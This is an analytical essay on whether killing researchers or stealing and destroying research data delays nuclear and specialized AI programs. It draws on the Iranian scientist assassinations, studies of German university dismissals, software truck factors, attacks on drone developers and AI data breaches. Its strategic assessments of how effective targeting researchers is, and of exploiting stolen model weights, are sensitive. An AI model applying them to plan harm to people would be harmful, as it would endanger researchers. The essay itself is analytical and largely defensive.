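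Much of what nuclear scientists know is tacit. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on personal experience that, if one generation failed to train the next, the world could in effect "uninvent" the bomb. A later team would have to rediscover much of what the surviving documents left out. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), from the Washington research institute CSIS, applies this idea to Iran and argues that losing experienced people can matter as much as losing buildings, even for jobs such as running centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

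Ambassador Zarka went further, saying that the loss of the whole group had set the program back by many years, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack on Iran's nuclear know-how* (2025). He represented the government that had ordered the killings, and he made the claim within days of the war, before anyone could have seen how Iran would cope.

Killings may also scare surviving scientists into quitting. Cohen said in the 2021 interview that some Iranian scientists had left the program after Israel warned them, even indirectly. This is hard to check, because scientists who quit for fear of the Mossad have little reason to announce it. The disruption after June 2025 was more visible. According to Al Majalla, Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who had been teaching at universities. A scientist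 in hiding can presumably still do calculations, but will find it harder to run a laboratory or train students.

Fear does not deter everyone, though. Abbasi-Davani narrowly survived a bombing in November 2010 and was running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization within a year or so. Not long before Israel killed him in 2025, he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

### Who was left

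In the same period Abbasi-Davani also said that he had handed his duties in the program to younger colleagues, and The National's *Can Israel kill off Iran's nuclear programme?* (2025) raises the question of why he was still on the target list. With an average age of 60, the eleven were the most experienced people available, but they had also had the most time to teach others.

When the Amad Plan was winding down in 2003, its leaders held eight days of meetings on how to keep the ability to build a weapon. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israel killed in June 2025, wanted the team to document everything it had done. Ali-Mohammadi, who died in 2010, wanted to keep good staff in related scientific work. Abbasi-Davani and others then spent two decades building up university departments from which a secret program could recruit. All of this comes from the Institute's own report, and it partly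 weakens the Institute's claim that a few people held the crucial knowledge. The claim keeps some force because the oldest documents would not have covered the latest work, and Israel had also targeted the archive.

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialized in nonproliferation, made the simplest objection in the Arab News report, which was that the blueprints will survive and the next generation of doctoral students will be able to work out the rest. Iranian officials naturally agreed, and one spoke of hundreds of scientists ready to replace the dead. More believably, the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill but could be filled.

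Tobey objects that it is hard to choose the right targets. Nuclear weapons programs involve hundreds of key people, and their relative importance changes as the work goes on. Theorists matter early, engineers later, and the technicians who operate the machinery may be the hardest to do without. An attacker needs to know who will solve the next problem, but has better information about who was important in the past.

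If the first targets have replacements, an attacker can go after the replacements too. In June 2025, Pavel Podvig, an expert on nuclear arms, asked where this would stop and whether states would end up killing physics students. Less than a year later, a little-known former doctoral student was dead, and an Israeli source was describing potential replacements as targets.

Hecker and Milani had already warned of a different harm. In their summary of *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, an article for the Bulletin, they argue that reducing nuclear danger depends on international cooperation among the experts who were being attacked. Siegfried Hecker once directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, so he knows what weapons scientists can do. But their argument is about long-run nuclear risk, and a state that believes it has a few months left may not care about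 that.

### How long was the delay?

The most useful estimates come from American intelligence. Before the June 2025 war, analysts thought Iran would need about three to six months to produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon. Afterward they put it at about nine months to a year, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2026). By these estimates, the bombing and killings together added about half a year.

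Two months into the 2026 war, the estimate was still nine months to a year, although Israel had killed the head of SPND and its research chief. This could mean that the new deaths made little difference, or that the estimate depends mostly on uranium, which nobody had destroyed or removed.

The Institute thinks the intelligence agencies are wrong. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute's May 2026 assessment gives Iran a low chance of completing a working weapon even over one to two years, because of the damage to equipment, buildings and personnel. Before June 2025, the usual estimate was that Iran could complete one in under six months, with a high chance of success.

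Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. The intelligence figure is a length of time, while the Institute's founder, David Albright, stresses the risk that a bomb would not function as intended. Suppose that each attempt at a bomb takes $T$ months and works with probability $p$, and that the builders start over after a failure. They will need $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected wait is

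$$\frac{T}{p}.$$

With $T = 12$ and $p = 0.8$, that is 15 months. If the experts' deaths lower $p$ to 0.3 without changing $T$, it rises to 40 months. These probabilities are invented, and the formula exaggerates the delay because builders learn from their failures. But it shows how a team could lose a lot of know-how and still need the same time for each attempt.

An inexperienced team can also choose an easier design. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear expert at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran had enough uranium and knowledge left to build a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. This design doesn't need the precisely timed explosives that six of the eleven had expertise in. Grajewski thought Iran could theoretically make a rapid push for a weapon within one to two years of the war's end.

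None of these figures measures the effect of the killings alone. The killings of 2010 to 2012 happened in the same years as international sanctions and Stuxnet, which destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges. Diplomacy then produced the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2025, the scientists died during the same twelve days in which Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants and the weapons laboratories. Isolating the effect of the killings would require a case in which scientists died and nothing else changed.

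Fakhrizadeh's death is the closest case to the loss of a whole group of scientists. The Washington Post reported at the time that it would have little effect on Iran's current nuclear program, as the Bulletin noted when it republished Tobey's article. This is weak evidence, though, because Fakhrizadeh was one man and died 17 years after the Amad Plan ended.

The effects of killing scientists and destroying plants may not be separable, even in principle. A country most needs people who know how to build a centrifuge plant when its plants are in ruins. Their deaths might have set Iran back very little while the plants were running, but might set it back years now. Fitzpatrick made a similar point, that attacks on both people and buildings set a program back further than attacks on either alone, though Iran could still recover.

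There is also some doubt about what the killings delayed. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say that Iran halted its warhead work in 2003. Israel and some experts believe that it secretly preserved important parts. If the agencies are right, the killings lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb if its leaders ever decided to, rather than delaying one it was already building.

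### Enrichment kept growing

Power stations use uranium enriched to less than 4%, while weapons need about 90%. The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran at the low end. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, Iran installed more advanced centrifuges, and in April 2021, less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, it began enriching to 60%. By May 2025 it had produced more than 400 kilograms at that level, according to IAEA figures in the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

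Most of the victims did not work on enrichment, so this growth does not prove that the killings failed. Of the eleven scientists on Israel's 2025 list, only two had done theoretical work on centrifuges. Two of the six earlier victims did work on the fuel side, Hassanpour at a conversion plant and Ahmadi Roshan at Natanz, and their deaths had no visible lasting effect on the totals. The growth tracks the fate of the 2015 deal far more closely than it tracks the deaths.

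Enrichment helps explain why Israel targeted the scientists again. By 2025, Israel feared that it had already failed to suppress enrichment, according to To Vima's *Inside 'Operation Narnia,' the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off*. The people who could turn the uranium into a weapon looked like the remaining bottleneck.

The bombing then disabled the plants, which two decades of killings had not done. Albright said in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) that Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges before June 2025 and that none were enriching a year later. Most of the uranium seems to have survived. The Institute estimated in summer 2026 that 265 to 287 kilograms might lie buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*.

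### Uranium and software

A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialized plants. An enemy can bomb the plants, inspectors can visit them, and exporters can refuse to sell parts for them. The scientists are therefore only one of several things a nuclear program needs. A small software program that runs on a few ordinary chips needs nothing like the enrichment plant at Natanz, so its researchers are a much larger share of what an enemy can attack.

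However, software preserves more of its makers' work than uranium does. Four hundred kilograms of enriched uranium contain no instructions for building a bomb. A trained AI system already does its job, and a colleague with the weights and code can copy and run it without understanding how its makers developed it, although improving it without that understanding is harder.

Testing is also far easier for an AI program. A country that explodes a nuclear device reveals its weapons program, so Iranian weapons designers have had to rely on simulations, partial experiments and the judgment of experienced scientists. Scientists connected to SPND visited Russian institutions at least twice in 2024, looking for laser technology that would let them study an implosion without a nuclear test, according to Al Majalla. A new programmer on a drone project can privately run the system thousands of times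 in a simulator and learn by trial and error much of what a predecessor knew. This is harder for a team building a submarine detector, because it needs submarines to test the detector on.

The effect of killing scientists also depends on the size of the program. Tobey finds it difficult to imagine a country with enough scientists to support a nuclear weapons program but too few to continue it after losing several. This is a good argument about Iran, which may have thousands of people working in the field, but it does not apply to an AI program with a staff of twenty, where losing several people could remove everyone who understands the method.

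## How badly would a specialized AI program be hurt by losing its researchers?

Losing researchers could stop a specialized AI program for months or longer if only one person has each critical skill. If two or three people have each of those skills, the program would more likely slow down and recover. Nobody has measured this for a secret AI program, but economists have measured what happens when universities lose scientists.

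### Dismissals and bombs in German universities

It is hard to tell how much scientists matter compared with their laboratories, because good scientists go to good laboratories and attract money for better ones. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, got around this problem by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of mostly Jewish scientists from German and Austrian universities and the Allied bombing of those universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05.

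*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), an earlier version of the article, explains the method in more detail. The data cover 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. A department's output is the number of papers its scientists published in leading journals around each date.

The dismissals began in April 1933 and by 1940 had removed about 15% of physicists, 14% of chemists and 19% of mathematicians. They hit departments unevenly. Göttingen lost ten of its 16 mathematicians, while Heidelberg lost three of its five mathematicians and none of its physicists. The bombing was uneven too. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and their bombers could not have picked out a particular department, so which buildings burned was largely a matter of luck.

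In simplified form, Waldinger estimated the equation

$$Y_{dt} = \beta_t D_d + \gamma_t B_d + \alpha_d + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

where $Y_{dt}$ is the output of department $d$ in year $t$, $D_d$ is the number of scientists it lost to the dismissals, and $B_d$ is the percentage of its buildings that bombs destroyed. The term $\alpha_d$ allows for some departments always being better than others, $\tau_t$ covers whatever affected all departments in that year, and $\varepsilon_{dt}$ is what remains unexplained. Because $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ can differ from year to year, they show how long each kind of damage lasted.

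A standard deviation measures how widely the departments' output was spread. If output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a fall of 0.05 would move it to the 48th. The average department had ten scientists, so a 10% loss means one person.

The biggest difference was that losing scientists set departments back for much longer than bombing did. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, and by 1970 they may have been slightly ahead, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better facilities. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost 50 years after the dismissals began. Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output by about a third between 1933 and 1980.

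Some scientists mattered far more than others. Losing one from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, which would move a median department down to between the 24th and the 5th percentile. Top scientists attract other good scientists, and departments that lost them hired weaker scientists for decades. These departments also trained weaker doctoral students and later hired some of them.

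The fourfold difference between the effects of losing people and losing buildings is probably too large. Waldinger's first measurement after the bombing is from 1950, when universities had had five years to rebuild. Universities could also move a bombed-out department into another department's rooms. When Waldinger measured the damage across all of a university's science buildings, the effect of a 10% loss rose to 0.11, and correcting for errors in the damage records raised it to 0.13. That is still less than the effect of losing people, but the gap is much smaller.

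The long persistence would also be of little use to most saboteurs. A state that wants to delay a rival's submarine detector by three years gains nothing if the rival hires worse researchers decades later. It needs the loss to have an immediate effect on the researchers who remain, but the German scientists who stayed did not become less productive, even when they had lost excellent colleagues.

### When a leading scientist dies

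Losing a researcher does hurt close collaborators' work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the coauthors of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Working on the same problem as someone apparently matters more than working near them, and the members of a small AI team do both.

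A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined how a star scientist's death affects the whole field. It compared the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active between 1975 and 2003 with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published about 9% more.

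Outsiders write most of the papers in any subfield, so their increased output made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. Total output rose by around 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research and wrote an unusually large share of the papers that later became highly cited. They had apparently stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own subfield, not because the stars blocked them through control of grants or journals.

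The collaborators' output within the subfield fell 21%, much more than the 5% to 8% drop in coauthors' overall output. The two studies measure output differently, but the gap suggests that many collaborators kept working and moved to other subfields, whereas a government can tell its employees to stay in the same one.

### Why a secret program is different

The evidence about newcomers carries over least to a secret program. Outsiders can enter an open field because they can read its journals and see that a leading figure has died, but they can't volunteer for a program they don't know exists. So a secret program would bear the loss to the dead scientist's collaborators without the compensating gain from newcomers, while the open field around it might do rather well. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, where teams and fields may be structured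 differently.

Members of a university department also depend on each other much less than people building a single AI system do. Ten professors run perhaps ten projects, and if one professor leaves, the other nine projects go on. But if ten people are building one submarine detector and lose the only person who can label the recordings, the engineers may soon have nothing useful to do. An average taken from universities could therefore badly understate the damage.

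The evidence from universities could also overstate the harm. A university fills a vacancy slowly, from whoever applies, but a defense ministry can transfer a specialist from another project within a week. Published papers are also a poor measure of whether a machine works, because counting them misses the work of the engineer who finds out why the buoys keep dropping their connection.

### What the code leaves out

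The harm to a team from losing a member depends on how much that person knew and never wrote down. Documents record tacit knowledge badly because people do not notice most of what they know. An engineer who has trained a sonar classifier forty times can tell which strange readings are harmless and remembers why the team abandoned the method that looks best on paper. The code contains the method the team chose but usually no record of the ones that failed.

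AI research offers an unusually direct test of how much can be rebuilt from published papers alone. Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes attempts to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. About 64% of the attempts succeeded. In 50 cases Raff wrote to the authors with questions. The attempt succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where they replied, but in only one of the 24 where they did not. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, so the replies probably don't explain the whole difference. But the difference is so large that it suggests access to the researcher can be more useful than the paper when the problem is hard.

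A team that loses a member is in a better position than Raff was, because it still has the code, but the remaining members may not understand all of it. A software project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose loss, for example by being hit by a truck, would leave it unable to continue. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino et al., 2016) estimated this number for 133 popular projects, some with hundreds of contributors, from records of who had written which files. It was one or two in 65% of the projects.

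The estimate is rough, and only about half of the developers who commented on it at least partly agreed. People who have written little of a program can still understand it. Projects also survive such losses more often than the term suggests. In a 2019 study of 1,932 popular projects, a team again led by Avelino found 315 that had lost all their key developers. New developers kept 128 of these (41%) going. Most of them weren't paid for the work, so a government that badly wants its detector should manage better than 41%, though it would still have to find people who are allowed to see the code.

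### Two people for every skill

The standard protection is to make sure that more than one person can do each job. Suppose a program needs $s$ critical skills, each held by $k$ people, and each person has a probability $p$ of becoming unavailable during a year. If these losses are independent, the probability that the program loses at least one skill completely is about

$$1 - (1 - p^k)^s.$$

Suppose a program depends on ten skills and has a 10% chance of losing any given person within a year. If only one person holds each skill, the program has a 65% chance of losing at least one skill that year. With two holders per skill, the chance falls to about 10%, and with three to about 1%, so most of the benefit comes from adding the second person.

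A program can lose researchers without being attacked. People fall ill, retire and take better jobs, so a sensible manager would have researchers share their skills even if there were no saboteurs. This means that sharing skills takes unusually little extra effort as a defense against sabotage. But a second person has to spend time learning each skill instead of building, and everyone who learns a secret could leak it, so managers who fear spies more than assassins may choose to depend on a few people.

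The assumption that losses are independent is weak. Two specialists may travel in the same car or accept offers from the same company, and Israel's attacks in June 2025 killed many Iranian scientists within days. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an event that removes everyone who holds some critical skill. This raises the total risk of losing the skill from 10% to about 14% with two holders, and from 1% to about 6% with three. Adding more holders cannot bring the risk below 5%. A holder who works somewhere else, or good records in another building, would help.

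### Who is hard to replace

Much of what an AI engineer knows is public. Researchers publish their methods and often their code, and many teams use the same software libraries, so a new engineer from another company will recognize most of the methods and tools. Many people in the field also change jobs. A drone program can advertise for someone who has trained a vision system and get applicants, whereas a nuclear weapons program can't advertise for someone who has designed a warhead.

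Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, argues that top AI researchers are nonetheless scarce enough to be strategic targets. As evidence, Frazier cites a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta had offered many of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Frazier also cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised the industry with a strong and cheap model. DeepSeek had only about 200 researchers, and roughly a quarter of them had spent time at American institutions. Frazier infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by impeding the return of those roughly 50 people, but offers this as an illustration and does not endorse it.

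The inference is weak. Losing the 50 researchers would still leave DeepSeek with 150, and nothing shows that the 50 were the ones it could not do without. Rich companies will pay huge bonuses to get a few months ahead of each other, so a bonus doesn't prove that someone is irreplaceable. Frazier's own list of crucial experts includes three people who had already left OpenAI, among them cofounder Ilya Sutskever and former technology chief Mira Murati. OpenAI carried on without them, but it is a huge company. A team of twenty might not carry on if it lost its equivalents of Sutskever and Murati in the same year.

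The people hardest for a specialized program to replace may be experts in its subject rather than AI researchers. A submarine detector needs people to label its recordings, and few can identify a class of submarine from a few seconds of noise. Those who can learned to do it over years in a navy, from secret recordings, and most of them work for other countries' navies. Replacements also need security clearances, so the program could hire an excellent engineer within weeks and then wait a year before letting that engineer see the data. In protein design, laboratory scientists who know which results to distrust are similarly hard to replace, though the program can recruit them internationally and they don't need clearances.

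Because researchers can move, a rival can also remove them without hurting anyone, by hiring them. Most of the scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany emigrated, and the majority found university posts abroad, many in the United States and Britain. A government that can offer a good salary and a visa might damage a small foreign program more than it could with threats, and it would also gain the researchers' knowledge. Hiring works poorly against people who can't leave or don't want to, which probably includes most of those who work on secret military data.

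### AI agents on the team

All the evidence so far comes from a time when only people did research. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do part of it. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

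A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October without human help, up from 23% in March. The results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs a finished model.

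AI agents are a great help to a small program that has just lost an engineer. They can watch training runs, a job that used to depend on one experienced person's judgment. They can also read all of the dead or departed engineer's code in minutes and answer a successor's questions about it, much as the more helpful authors did for Raff. And because people have to give agents written instructions, a team that works with them leaves a far better record of its failed attempts than one that discusses its work in person.

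The agents still need people. According to The Rundown AI, a human had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours, and OpenAI's success rates leave out uncertain outcomes. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. So agents can currently replace a lost researcher's hands-on work better than their judgment. They may help least with secret sonar recordings, since their training data probably included few of them. But if the success rate keeps doubling about every seven months, arguments that some engineers are irreplaceable will soon be outdated.

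AI agents would reduce the program's need for researchers, but the compute to run them would offset part of that gain. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, a team of twenty would spend $48,000 a day, about six times what it cost to train Ataraxos, the Stratego system. A small team would surely use less AI per person than OpenAI, which doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Even so, a program that needs only a few gaming cards to train its system could come to depend on a data center for its agents, unless it uses weaker ones that run on its own chips.

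### The attacks on drone developers

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, attackers have targeted people who develop specialized military technology. Meduza's *A second Russian drone developer was targeted within a week* describes a shooting and a car bombing in Russia in the summer of 2026. Russian investigators' preliminary theory is that Ukrainian intelligence organized the bombing. The Kyiv Independent's *Top Defense Ministry advisor injured in allegedly targeted Russian drone strike* (2026) describes an attack on a Ukrainian communications expert, who says Russia targeted him personally.

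In Germany, prosecutors also charged two people with spying on a businessman who supplied drones to Ukraine, allegedly in preparation for his murder (Hyatt, 2026, *Two charged for assisting Russian assassination plot against German drone manufacturer*). The prosecutors did not name him, but the newspaper Die Zeit did. The evidence in the case of a Ukrainian arms manufacturer is much weaker. Myronyshena (2026), in *Rumors are slightly exaggerated*, traces the claim to a journalist who cited one source and said that the information needed checking.

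| 2026 | Target | Role | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Stefan Thumann, Germany | Executive: head of the drone maker Donaustahl | Police arrested one of two suspects before any attack | Hyatt |
| April 20 | Serhii Beskrestnov, Ukraine | Technical expert: adviser to the defense minister | Drones hit his home and injured him | The Kyiv Independent |
| July 29 | Andrey Cherezov, Russia | Engineer: chief designer of the Ovod drone | A gunman wounded him | Meduza |
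| August 4 | Vladimir Tkachuk, Russia | Executive: head of the drone maker Uraldronzavod | A car bomb wounded him and killed his driver | Meduza |
| October 1 (date of report) | Denys Shtilierman, Ukraine | Executive: co-owner of the arms maker Fire Point | Unverified report of an attempt | Myronyshena |

Of the five targets, only Cherezov is clearly an engineer who designed the weapon in question. Tkachuk worked for a chain of pharmacies before the full-scale invasion. He then raised money for drones through a social media channel that now has more than 660,000 subscribers, and built a factory with the money. Losing him might badly hurt a company's funding and organization but take away hardly any technical knowledge. None of the five is known to have died, and there are no published production figures to show whether the attacks slowed production.

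There is little sign that AI had anything to do with it. The Ovod and the Upyr, which Tkachuk's factory makes, are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a human pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Meduza does not mention AI in connection with either. *Assassination Attempts Target AI Drone Developers in Russia-Ukraine War*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, calls the targeted programs "AI-enabled," but an AI system wrote the description, which names none of the victims. AI-guided drones are in use. One killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but it was a Molniya, a different drone from the ones Cherezov and Tkachuk's factory make.

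Russia and Ukraine increasingly target the managers and engineers of drone companies, according to ForUA's *Війна виходить за межі фронту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Fox News report. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Launches Manhunt for Europe’s Top Defense Executives, FT Reports* describes a similar campaign outside the war zone, in which Russian military intelligence reportedly uses criminal networks. Drone companies are now adding AI to their products, and their AI engineers work for the same firms as the people already under attack. These attacks are not evidence that a state has tried to stop an AI program by killing its researchers, but they suggest that such an attempt would not be surprising.

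### Guarding researchers

So far, hackers have been a greater threat to AI researchers than physical attacks. In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint found that a Chinese-speaking group had sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people, all with ties to the same leading American AI organization. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* calls such a narrow campaign rare. The hackers were probably trying to steal secrets rather than harm anyone, but someone must have worked out which people to target.

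China protects its researchers partly by keeping them at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travelers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain one as a bargaining chip. Frazier's remark about DeepSeek's 50 researchers, published a few months later, shows that the second worry had some basis. But researchers who can't travel learn less from foreign colleagues, and the best may prefer to work in a country that lets them leave.

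Frazier wants the United States to protect its experts as seriously as it protects its chips and power plants, and suggests several ways to do so. The most ambitious resembles witness protection, with guards and perhaps a move to a safer city, but no new identities. It would have to be voluntary because the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict people's movement. The government could instead subsidize companies that guard their own staff. The most modest option is a channel for AI companies to tell the FBI and other agencies about suspicious messages or planned trips abroad.

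Each has problems, several of which Frazier raises. Moving experts to the same city makes them cheaper to guard but also easier to find. Researchers may not want the government to know their travel plans, and they have some historical reason for this. Frazier recalls Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who traveled the world collecting knowledge about crops and whose own government arrested him in 1940. It is also unclear who would qualify. The experts Frazier names are mostly famous founders and executives, some of whom probably have bodyguards already. A specialized program's most critical person may be a sonar analyst unknown outside the building, and that obscurity offers some protection.

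Fear of further attacks could do more damage than the loss of any one researcher. Frazier imagines an attack on a few experts at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area, after which others stay away from work, leave the field or move abroad. This seems more plausible for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a frightened AI engineer can quickly find well-paid work on something harmless. Guards might therefore be worth having even if they never stop an attack, as long as they make people feel safe enough to stay.

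Witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year, and Frazier expects guarding people who keep their names to cost more. Protecting a team of twenty would therefore cost at least $1.6 million a year. The same money would pay for several more specialists to learn skills that only one person on the team has, and they would be just as useful if that person left for a better job.

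## What does an attacker gain by stealing, destroying or corrupting research data?

An attacker who steals research data learns what a rival knows but rarely slows the rival down. Destroying the data can cause a long delay if no copy survives and the rival can't easily collect the data again. Corrupting the data could do more harm than either, since the rival keeps building on false results, but the attacker can seldom tell whether it has worked.

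Even if a team protects its researchers and teaches every critical skill to two people, it can still lose the files they all work from. For a submarine detector, those files may contain years of recordings made at sea.

### The archive in the Tehran warehouse

On the last night of January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a vault on the outskirts of Tehran to steal the records of the Amad Plan, according to Ynetnews' *Iran's great nuclear deception*. They also found many CDs and asked their commanders whether to take those too.

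The raiders took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Israeli officials put this at about a fifth of the whole archive. The team behind the report, from Harvard's Belfer Center, flew to Israel for a briefing a year after the raid. None of them could authenticate documents or read Farsi, so they couldn't rule out forgery, and Iran denies that the archive is genuine. They still found it convincing because it was so detailed and matched public information so well.

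The documents changed what outsiders believed about Iran's past. In 2015 the IAEA had concluded that the weapons work never got beyond feasibility studies and some useful skills. Israeli officials read the archive as showing that, by the time Iran's leaders halted most of the work in 2003, Iran had finished a bomb design and was preparing to manufacture five weapons. American and Israeli intelligence had known about a tunnel that Iran dug for making bomb parts, but neither had realized it was for nuclear work.

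Nearly all of this was 15 years old, though. The papers mostly end in the mid-2000s. They are excellent evidence of how close Iran was to a bomb in 2003, but they reveal little about what it wanted after the mid-2000s or how close it was in 2018.

Israel's larger gain was political. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the capture of the archive on April 30, 2018, and Israel gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. President Trump left the nuclear deal eight days after the announcement. He had threatened to do so long before, so the archive probably helped him justify the decision rather than prompting it.

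The effect on inspections took longer. IAEA inspectors had been investigating four Iranian sites since 2019, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). At least one, Varamin, appears in the stolen archive under another name, as Iran International notes. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the sites had been part of a secret nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). On June 12 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day.

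Going public also had a drawback. In the months after Netanyahu's speech, satellites photographed Iran emptying a second warehouse, where Israel later said Iran had kept equipment from the weapons program. By the time inspectors got there in 2019, most of the contents were gone. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the speech may have alerted Iran to the danger.

Nothing suggests that the theft slowed Iran down. According to Israeli officials, about 70% of the Amad staff had moved to its successor, SPND. Arnold and colleagues thought Iran was in a strong position to restart if it could get the uranium. If the archive helped end the nuclear deal, it also contributed to the surge in enrichment that followed.

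### Four terabytes from Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026, hackers got into its systems through a software library they had tampered with, in an attack that affected thousands of companies (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

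Most of this was probably not training data. Based on court filings and the hackers' own claims, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, which would make up over 70% of the total. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder downloaded data. It mentions only personal information, but Mercor wrote it for the people whose details were taken, so it would be unlikely to discuss customers' datasets anyway. In April, reports that the hackers had reached those datasets were still unconfirmed.

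According to The Next Web, the AI companies worried most that the files might reveal how they choose, label and use their data. A competitor can pay experts to produce a similar dataset, but finding out which of many possible datasets is worth paying for takes much longer. A thief who gets the records of failed attempts can avoid repeating them.

Mercor seems to have come through the data theft surprisingly well. Meta suspended its work with the company, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Mercor reportedly paid a ransom, according to *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, though it was unclear whether the hackers would release or sell the data anyway. By July, Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October, though the talks were at an early stage (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a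 $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

Stealing this sort of data may soon be unnecessary. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A foreign program that wants examples written by American doctors could then order them.

The people who robbed Mercor wanted money, and so, it seems, did the criminals who took datasets in October 2026 from Fireworks, a company that runs AI systems for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins that month. A navy, by contrast, could steal a rival's labelled sonar recordings to learn which of its own submarines the rival had recorded. If it also stole the model weights, it could run recordings of its submarines through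 the detector to find out which ones the detector misses. It could then quieten the submarines that the detector picks up, or send them elsewhere. The rival would still finish its detector on time, but the detector would be much less useful.

This is the only way theft alone can defeat a specialized program, and it works only while the owner doesn't know about the theft. An owner who discovers it can collect new recordings and retrain. For a small system, retraining is easier than collecting the recordings.

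### Counting the copies

Suppose that a team keeps three copies of its data on servers connected to its network, and that an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each one. If the three chances are independent, the probability that all the copies vanish is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512,$$

or about 51%. Now suppose the team replaces one of them with a copy on a disconnected drive in another building, which the attacker has only a 10% chance of destroying:

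$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.064.$$

The risk falls to about 6%. Adding a fourth connected copy instead would have reduced it only to 41%.

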